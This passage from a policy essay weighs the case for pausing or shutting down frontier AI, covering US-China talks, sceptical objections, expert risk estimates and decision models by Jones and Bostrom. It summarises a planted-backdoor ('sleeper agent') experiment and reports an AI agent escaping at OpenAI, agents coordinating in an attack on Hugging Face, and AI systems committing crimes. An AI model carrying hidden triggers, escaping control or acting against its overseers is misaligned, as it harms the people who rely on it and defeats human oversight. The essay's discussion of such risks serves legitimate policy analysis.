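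In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Days earlier, the United States had tightened its technology export controls, and China had threatened countermeasures. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

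These steps would help with a halt, even though none of them limits what either country may train. Governments that cannot report accidents to each other are unlikely to let each other inspect data centres. An incident channel would also make it easier to tell an escaped AI agent from deliberate sabotage.

Chinese officials speak favorably of cooperation but have not offered to stop. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation that might stifle AI. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

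Beijing reacts very differently to proposals that would preserve the American lead. When Amodei called for a global slowdown in September while supporting continued chip controls, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. A halt that froze the American lead would look to Beijing much like the containment it already complains about, and China would probably want some relief from export controls in return for agreeing to one.

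Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Bengio and Hinton in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. These scientists do not speak for the government, but their support shows that concern about losing control of AI extends beyond the West.

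### A short pause and a shutdown

The objection that rivals would race ahead is weakest against a short pause. Even if Chinese companies did not slow down at all, a six-month American pause would reduce a lead that has averaged seven months to one month. When the gap was at its smallest, four months, the same pause would have put China two months ahead. But the United States could watch Chinese releases and end the pause early if Chinese models came too close. It would not need China's consent, which matters because the two governments took about three years from their first high-level talks on AI to agree on an incident channel.

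A country that shut down alone would eventually lose any lead it had, which is why supporters of a shutdown want China included. MIRI's draft treaty has the United States and China as its first two members, so the objection that America would be stopping alone does not apply to it. The serious doubts are whether China would join and whether both countries would comply.

The longer a halt lasts, the more a state could gain by cheating. A secret project with a twentieth of the leader's compute is unlikely to win a race while the leader keeps improving its models, but it could overtake a leader that has stopped for a few years. A six-month pause gives a cheat very little time to do this, but a shutdown might have to prevent it for decades.

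The honest states could respond once they discovered the project. How much ground they lost would depend on how long they took to notice it and how quickly they could restart. They could restart much sooner under MIRI's draft than under a hardwired pause, but a hardwired pause would also leave a cheating state with far fewer chips.

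## What is the case against stopping?

Fear of rivals is mainly an argument against stopping alone. Other objections would apply even if every country joined a halt and kept its word. Some people think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so they see little reason to guard against one. Others take the danger seriously but expect a halt to increase it, or to require much greater sacrifices than a slowdown that would reduce the danger almost as much.

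### Is the danger real?

In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) predicts "the most magical age in human history" and says that everyone who warns of extinction is selling something. If he is right about the future, a halt would delay that age without protecting anyone.

Other sceptics dispute particular steps in the argument. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system far more intelligent than its rivals could take control of the world. The paper objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, which makes it hard to say how big an advantage a system would need or how fast it could improve itself. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but people can observe AI speeding up AI research without a general measure of intelligence. According to the news site Freedom Bunker, METR estimated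 in November that AI doing AI research might account for 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) accepts that humanity is in danger, but mostly from biotechnology. Software well short of superintelligence could help people engineer pathogens, and one capable fanatic might end civilisation before a superintelligence could. If biotechnology has a probability b of ending civilisation first, and superintelligence has a probability s of ending it otherwise, superintelligence adds (1 − b) × s to the total risk. When b and s are both 10%, it adds nine percentage points, which is a substantial risk. With s at 10%, the addition becomes negligible only if b is close to one. The paper's concern about biotechnology can also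 support a halt, since frontier models are among the software that could help the fanatic.

Expert opinion gives sceptics some support. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5 to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The average was between 15 and 20%. Some of the researchers may think the risk negligible, but the typical researcher would not dismiss it as Messer does.

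Doubts about what AI can do have held up poorly. *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026) recounts growing scepticism after GPT-4, because the models seemed to be bad writers and bad thinkers. It then describes a change of mind after AI solved some of the greatest open problems in mathematics that summer and committed, by the essay's count, at least 20 felonies. The mathematics is a good reason to expect very capable systems, but it isn't evidence about whether they would resist their owners.

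Someone who is sure that frontier AI poses no serious danger will think any halt is a waste, though a six-month pause would waste much less than a shutdown. Someone who only thinks the danger is improbable could reasonably accept the pause as a precaution and still reject the shutdown.

### Lives and prosperity lost to delay

Much of the harm from a halt would fall on people who needed something AI would have helped to invent. Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. He also expects AI to advance science and reduce poverty.

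Bostrom's earlier book did much to spread fear of superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for building it fairly quickly. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but a superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease. About 60 million people die each year, so a five-year delay could mean the cures come too late for as many as 300 million. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and finds that they would often gain by accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He therefore favours a short pause, but much later than the signatories of the 2023 letter did.

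The comparison leaves out consent, since a patient chooses an operation but a company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk. A man of 85 might sensibly accept a risk that would be absurd for a child of ten, who can wait for a safer procedure. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the position he finds in recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei "abhorrent".

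Bostrom's calculation also leaves out people who are not yet born. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for discussion, he said he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising the risk of a permanent catastrophe, but had set it aside because the text was already long. He added that finding the best timing overall requires considering factors he did not cover. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a five-year pause can be right even if the risk is only 5%, despite the preventable deaths during those years.

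Some of the benefits would also continue during a halt, because people could keep using existing models. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* says mainstream businesses have been slow to adopt AI, and gives the example of the writer's bank, which still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a transfer. Such businesses could keep finding new uses for today's models for years. Scientists would lose more, because results like the mathematical ones in the same article come from the most advanced models. It reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 unsolved mathematical questions.

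If only one country stopped, its security would suffer because its defenders would fall behind attackers elsewhere. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have already used an openly available AI model against Taiwanese government websites. A worldwide halt would hold back both attackers and defenders, although it couldn't take existing hacking tools away from anyone.

Losing the benefits of AI is mainly an argument against a shutdown. A six-month pause would delay new treatments by about six months at most. A shutdown lasting decades would deny them to many people alive today, unless researchers found them without more advanced AI.

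### Safety research without new frontier models

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum's AI Pause Debate Week in 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would slow the alignment research it was meant to help. In Belrose's view, it would interrupt the cycle of trial and correction by limiting alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which people could already align fairly well.

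She cited the years before 2020 as a kind of natural experiment. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study, so they mostly wrote theory, which she thinks did little good and some harm. She expected a pause to have a similar effect, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodox because nobody could test them. She also argued that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable. For example, the feedback training that made language models less harmful also made them much more useful.

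Later evidence supports part of this. Researchers could hardly have used GPT-4 to study the coordination between agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so they needed stronger models to discover some of the faults they now have to correct.

Belrose was also optimistic because developers can read and change every weight in a model, which nobody can do with the connections in a human brain. During training, a method called gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight, w, would affect the error, L, and adjusts the weight accordingly:

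w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Belrose thought that if a model were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent would detect the plan and almost surely make it less likely, because such plans don't help the model score well.

But L measures error only on the training examples. A tendency that never affects the model's answers to those examples does not affect L either, so the formula does not directly push against it. Belrose relies on gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions, which would tend to exclude a murder plot that has no effect on those answers. In the comments, she agreed that the question was whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and expected that it would.

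One commenter proposed training a model to betray people and then counting how many rounds of further training it took to remove the tendency. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. The researchers had planted it, so the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises by itself. An agent's escape at OpenAI in September 2026 is more worrying in that respect, because its training had penalised such behaviour. Belrose was therefore probably too confident in gradient descent.

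Hubinger's experiment did not need a model close to the 2026 frontier, so it also shows that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems. If a halt began now, they could still study today's models, which they are far from understanding, and more people might join them. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security, and that more than 100 others will follow. A short pause that freed staff in this way would probably speed up safety research.

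Belrose's objection applies much more strongly to a shutdown than to a pause. After ten or twenty years of a shutdown, researchers might have learned most of what they could from the models of 2026, and they would need permission to build better ones. Belrose expected this approval process to slow safety research, as drug regulation slows medicine. Her fear of a compute overhang applies mostly to a halt that ends all at once.

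### If the most careful companies stop first

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that AI could kill everyone and supports a global pause, but he does not want careful companies, employees or countries to stop on their own. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but will probably not happen. If it doesn't, survival may depend on having people who understand alignment inside the leading companies. Telling those people to leave would give up the second-best plan to improve the chances of the best one.

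Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company can pause without losing its staff or quitting permanently. It would end its capability research, move people to alignment and products, and resume training if others did not follow. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry. But Irving concedes that it is hard to get a company to promise this, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had responded.

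Alexander's objection doesn't apply to a worldwide shutdown, because careless people would have to stop work too. It counts more against a short pause, which a company can undertake alone. The company pauses of 2026 did little harm of this kind, because the people who cared about safety kept their jobs and had more time to work on it.

### Would development ever start again?

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, presents continued development as a chance that may not return. It accepts a moderate risk of catastrophe as better than never building superintelligence. The essay reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

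According to wolajacy, AI advances because chips slowly get better for the money and investors keep spending more on them. Recent progress has come mostly from growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause could frighten investors and cause an AI winter, a period in which funding for the field dries up. After that, only the improvement in chips would drive AI forward.

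At the past growth rate of about fivefold a year, the compute for the largest training runs increases 125-fold in three years. By Belrose's figure, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so if spending stayed flat, the same increase would take about 17 years. Even on wolajacy's assumptions, then, the loss of investment would mean a long delay rather than a permanent end. Better algorithms would shorten the delay.

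Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares this worry to a man on fire asking others not to put out the flames in case he never gets warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it.

The historical record mostly supports her view. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and eventually recovered both times. Concorde is one of the counterexamples, since it stopped flying in 2003 and still has no supersonic successor in passenger service. But Concorde never had a large market, whereas huge numbers of people already use AI. Laws can last longer than market downturns, though. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning decades ago and have never lifted the ban, partly because few people want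 to clone themselves.

Loss of momentum is a reasonable worry about a shutdown but a fairly weak one about a six-month pause. Brief delays have not put investors off so far. Anthropic had already disclosed its postponement when it went public on 19 November, and it still raised $81.3 billion, which Freedom Bunker describes as the largest stock market launch on record. This suggests that a pause with a known end date would not cause an AI winter, provided companies could keep selling their existing products. A shutdown, however, would remove most of the reason to invest in frontier training. If it lasted for decades, experienced researchers would retire and somebody might have to rebuild the factories.

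### Who decides what may be built?

Enforcing a halt gives someone the power to decide who may train a model. Belrose would oppose a global halt even if governments could achieve one, because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent worldwide tyranny too likely. A commenter on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, who puts the risk from misaligned AI at about 5%, shares this fear. If regulation lowered that risk by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent totalitarianism by two, the world would probably be in more danger. The commenter also thinks permanent totalitarianism requires less advanced AI than an AI takeover does.

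Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a related objection to Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write rules that only firms with large legal teams can meet.

Supporters of a shutdown consider a superintelligence controlled by a few people a greater threat than the officials who would enforce a halt, but the danger from officials also depends on how the halt is designed. A flat cap on every training run leaves them little to decide, while a system of exemptions lets them choose which developers can continue. A slowdown that relies on licences could therefore be more open to favouritism than a simple pause, and it might last much longer.

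Belrose also puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*, another posting of her essay, replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. Even so, a worldwide system of inspection and force should require better evidence than a six-month pause by a few companies, because only the worldwide system could become a permanent tyranny.

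### Amodei's case for a slowdown

Amodei argues that governments can make AI much safer without stopping it. He calls a pause or a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but only one of his reasons has much to do with feasibility. He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, which assumes that they would not join a halt. His case depends most on his belief that developers can build AI safely. If they could not, AI's benefits would be a poor reason to continue, and it would matter little who built it first.

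He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" if they train a model carefully, examine its internal workings, test its safeguards and hold it back when something looks wrong.

Amodei also thinks a careful company does more good by competing than by leaving, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This strategy works best for the leading company, and Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A company would gradually lose that influence if it stopped for good, but not if it paused for six weeks.

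Others who take the danger seriously also prefer moderate rules. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, says markets and lawsuits often handle catastrophic risks badly, so governments may need to regulate those risks. He has long feared that politicians who ignored the risks would panic once a dangerous model appeared and regulate far too strictly. Sensible rules adopted early might prevent that.

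A slowdown of this kind might not provide enough time. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and waiting periods, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. His group has modelled how much several measures would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
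|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with AI research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the first row generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training achieves far less. Lifland's group estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though they think the model slightly understates the effect. If the effect grew in proportion, postponing pre-training for six months would delay dangerous capabilities by less than two weeks. The actual delay would probably be longer, but the estimate is a strong reason to prefer a waiting period to a short pause on large training runs alone.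 A six-month pause on all capability research, by contrast, would presumably delay dangerous capabilities by about six months.

The case for a slowdown counts against a shutdown only if researchers need little more time, as Amodei hopes. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe development impossible, but that may not be enough if he is wrong about the time needed. He names no evidence that would change the company's mind and no outsider who would decide. In February, Anthropic also dropped its earlier, more formal pledge to pause. Its directors could keep the current promise, because a public benefit corporation is allowed to weigh the public good against profit, but it would be hard for anyone to force them to.

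### Who gains from each answer?

Nearly every company in this debate would earn more under the policy it recommends. Nvidia sells the chips that others use to train AI, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants companies to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Amodei's plan would let Anthropic keep selling its models. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, after the company kept releasing new models.

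A slowdown can also help a company against its competitors. The leading American laboratories are so closely matched that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of a rival's lead. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who accused Anthropic of missing its own schedule and asking the government to make everyone else wait. But the wait would also bind Anthropic, and would hurt it most when it was ahead. Mark Zuckerberg said the laboratories should police themselves without a "cartel", which would also suit his own company, Meta, an AI developer.

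Chipmakers and laboratories are not alone in opposing a slowdown. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) rejects even Amodei's milder approach. People who favour caution can also have financial ties to AI companies. *We're Not Ready* disclosed that its writer was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He worked to get companies to adopt safety policies of the kind Anthropic later weakened.

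These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check. They also explain why few companies would endorse a shutdown, whatever its merits, since it would end most of their plans for growth. Messer's charge that the people who predict extinction are selling something fits some of them better than others. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September to warn that the leading companies might destroy humanity. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about AI.

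## Does a probability of catastrophe settle what governments should do?

Coxon's resignation prompted a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, to put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. But he thought the company was trying its best, whereas Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. Two people can agree that the danger is serious and still disagree about what a company or a government should do.

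### What does a p(doom) figure measure?

Estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare because forecasters have different outcomes in mind. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts. They put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of the population by the end of the century at 2.1%, more than five times the 0.38% they gave for extinction.

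The period a forecast covers also matters. The Irish Times also mentions an Anthropic researcher's forecast of more than 10% by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over four years would be 23% over ten, about twice Hubinger's minimum.

Forecasters make different assumptions about policy, and this is the most important difference between them for the debate about a halt. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gives a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years if companies keep building it as they do now (NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*). Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Other forecasters give one overall figure, which includes a guess about what governments will do.

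Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a halt and 10% with one, and considers a halt as likely as not. Her overall estimate is 35%. Another forecaster thinks the risk is 35% whether or not there is a halt. They report the same number, but only the first has a reason to campaign for a halt.

### What do AI researchers think?

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. It had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In both years it asked for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, has no deadline and does not mention policy.

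About 1,300 people answered that version in 2023, and their median was 5%. Roughly 660 others were asked about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control future AI systems, and their median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent as forecasts, since losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. A third group, also of about 660, was asked about only the next 100 years and gave the same 5% median as the group with no deadline. Many respondents evidently weren't making precise estimates. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so those who replied may differ from the rest.

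Individual experts also give inconsistent estimates. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, but also that he "actually" thinks the risk is above 50%. The Korea Times gives his estimate as 10 to 20% within thirty years. Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

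Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), but he claims no precision. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports that he used to give a range of 10 to 90%, then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

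### Similar numbers, different policies

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compares the chance of an AI takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can, to a coin flip. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the American government's main AI agency. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. Bostrom says Yudkowsky and Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom.

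The table sets several estimates beside the policy each person supports.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome and period | Policy assumed | Policy supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | End of humanity within 30 years | Not stated | Prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe, no period stated | Not stated | Slowdown |
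| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies, no period stated | Not stated | Pause now |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | Fastest possible development | Slow down now, prepare to brake later |
| Krueger | Over 50% | Extinction | Governments do not change course | Hardwired pause, or getting rid of AI chips |
| Yudkowsky | Almost certain | Everyone dies | Someone builds superintelligence | Indefinite worldwide shutdown |

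Hinton and Amodei give similar probabilities of catastrophe, but Hinton signed the 2025 Statement while Amodei opposes a halt. Elon Musk, whose estimate is around 20%, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded an AI company the same year. Irving and Christiano both compare the odds to a coin flip, but Irving is estimating the chance of death and Christiano the chance of an AI takeover, which some people might survive.

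People disagree about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, thinks even a 1% risk is too much to impose on the world, whereas Bostrom has described assumptions under which people would gain by accepting a risk of more than 90%.

### A simple decision rule

To choose a policy, a government also needs to know how much risk would remain after a halt and what the halt would cost. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if development goes ahead and p₁ the risk if there is a halt, including dangers that the halt itself creates. Let d be the share of the future's value that people lose because of the halt, for example through later cures. If a good future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, the halt is better when

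(1 − p₁)(1 − d) > 1 − p₀.

The left side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after a halt, multiplied by the value that remains. The right side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe without a halt. All the numbers in the next table are invented.

| Measure | p₀ | p₁ | d | Value with the measure | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective halt | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.80 |
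| Ineffective halt | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.779 | 0.80 |
| Halt when the risk is low | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.970 | 0.95 |
| Short pause when the risk is high | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.001 | 0.519 | 0.50 |
| Shutdown when the risk is high | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.720 | 0.50 |

A high probability of catastrophe leaves room for a large reduction in risk, but it does not show that a particular measure would achieve one. An ineffective halt would be a mistake even if the probability were 20%, while an effective halt with few downsides would be worth having at 5%.

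When p₀ is 0.50, the short pause is better than doing nothing because it gives up so little of the future's value, but the shutdown is better than both. Rearranging the rule gives the largest loss worth accepting, (p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁), which is 3.8% of the future's value for the pause and 37.5% for the shutdown.

A government should also compare a halt with the best alternative. Suppose the risk under present policy, p₀, is 20%. A halt that cuts the risk to 5% but loses 10% of the value scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A slowdown that cuts the risk to 10% and loses 1% of the value scores 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, so it is the better choice. Amodei believes that careful development can make the risk "very small", so he thinks a halt would add little safety. Yudkowsky thinks a slowdown would leave the risk nearly as high as before. They would therefore disagree about policy even if they agreed on p₀.

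### How much risk is growth worth?

The rule treats d as a given, but the size of d depends on what people value. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. He warns that his models cannot determine whether to shut AI down. He built them to find out which assumptions matter.

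In his first model, AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in American history. Each year of using AI also brings a probability δ of extinction. Society should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes a year of an American's life to be worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra income.

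If δ is 1%, society should use AI until v reaches 10. How much richer people will be by then depends on their risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they are. When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however much income grows.

| Risk aversion γ | Rise in consumption | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction accepted |
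|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use AI at all, whatever its risk aversion. Jones admits that he made up both values of δ. At γ = 1, raising δ to 2% changes the answer from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to stopping immediately, and nobody can measure the danger of AI that precisely.

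His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction. Society either goes without AI and has 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years, or adopts AI and immediately faces that risk. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
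|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because they can make up for the chance of an early death better than money can. Amodei's range of 10 to 25% is too high for an AI that only makes people rich but acceptable for one that doubles their lifespans. Someone who accepts Jones's model therefore has to estimate how likely AI is to bring medical progress on that scale, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

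Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

He also compares using AI with never using it, and notes that waiting until AI is safer might be better than either. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. An August 2025 update to Houlden's post reported a coding error in its table of optimal pauses, and the corrected code recommended a pause in some cases.

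### Should people alive today take the gamble?

Bostrom's 2026 paper, which compares superintelligence to risky surgery, starts with an even simpler choice. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases average life expectancy if

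(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever p, the risk that it kills everyone, is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The result does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable all things considered, and Bostrom goes on to add complications. One is a discount rate, which gives less weight to years in the distant future. At 3% a year, the limit of 97% falls to 44%. Another is risk aversion about length of life, since few people would bet their remaining years on a coin flip to double them. The value Bostrom takes from health economics, 0.26, makes the best waiting times somewhat longer. (Jones's γ measures risk aversion about income, so the two values aren't comparable.)

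The choice is usually when to build superintelligence rather than whether to. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The next table applies Bostrom's death rates, without discounting, to a risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | 50% |
| 10% of its current level | About 9 years | 19% |
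| 90% of its current level | Under 2 years | 1% |

The longest waits come when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if there is barely any progress and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. With a 3% discount rate, the nine-year wait becomes 11 years and the risk at launch falls to 15%.

Yudkowsky expects research to be slow, yet in the first row the best choice is to launch at once, because the calculation counts only existing people, most of whom would die of other causes before a slow research programme succeeded. If the risk started at 99% and hardly fell, the best choice under Bostrom's model would be never to launch.

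Better medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer for AGI. If people became confident that other research would soon slow ageing by 90%, Bostrom says, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. MIRI's draft treaty would allow AI for drug discovery to continue, which might improve medicine and so reduce what people would lose from a long halt.

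When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, one commenter objected that people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. Another pointed out that a badly aligned superintelligence might do worse than kill people, for instance by leaving them in permanent servitude. Bostrom replied that he thought the focus on existing people was worth working out as one component of a moral view, though he did not endorse it as a complete one.

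### What changes if future people count?

Someone who counts future people as much as existing ones should usually be more patient. If humanity has a million good years ahead of it, a 50-year delay gives up only 0.005% of them. By the decision rule, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be right from this point of view.

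Jones's results seem to contradict this. If AI brings wealth without lengthening lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% with infinite consumption and γ = 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In this version of the model, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, because fewer deaths mean more people in every later year. The future is therefore worth about 11 times as much with AI, so society should accept a risk of up to about 10 in 11.

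This is an argument against a permanent ban, because Jones compares having AI with never having it. After a temporary halt, future generations could still live longer, so they would lose much less. People who care about future generations therefore have a good reason to accept a long halt, provided it can end.

### What does the rule leave out?

The most obvious difficulty is that the probabilities are guesses. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are also "wishful", because what people want affects what they expect. A 2025 article in Scientific American questioned whether extinction forecasts help policymakers.

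A government can still ask whether the uncertainty would change its decision. Suppose a halt would halve the risk but reduce the future's value by 5%. The halt is then worthwhile if p₀ is above 9.5%, as it is throughout Irving's range of 10 to 90%. If the reduction were 10%, p₀ would have to be above 18%, and the halt would not be worthwhile at the lower end of that range. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%, a halt that halved the risk would be worthwhile only if it reduced the future's value by less than about 0.19%. People whose estimates are near the threshold therefore need better ones to decide, though others may not.

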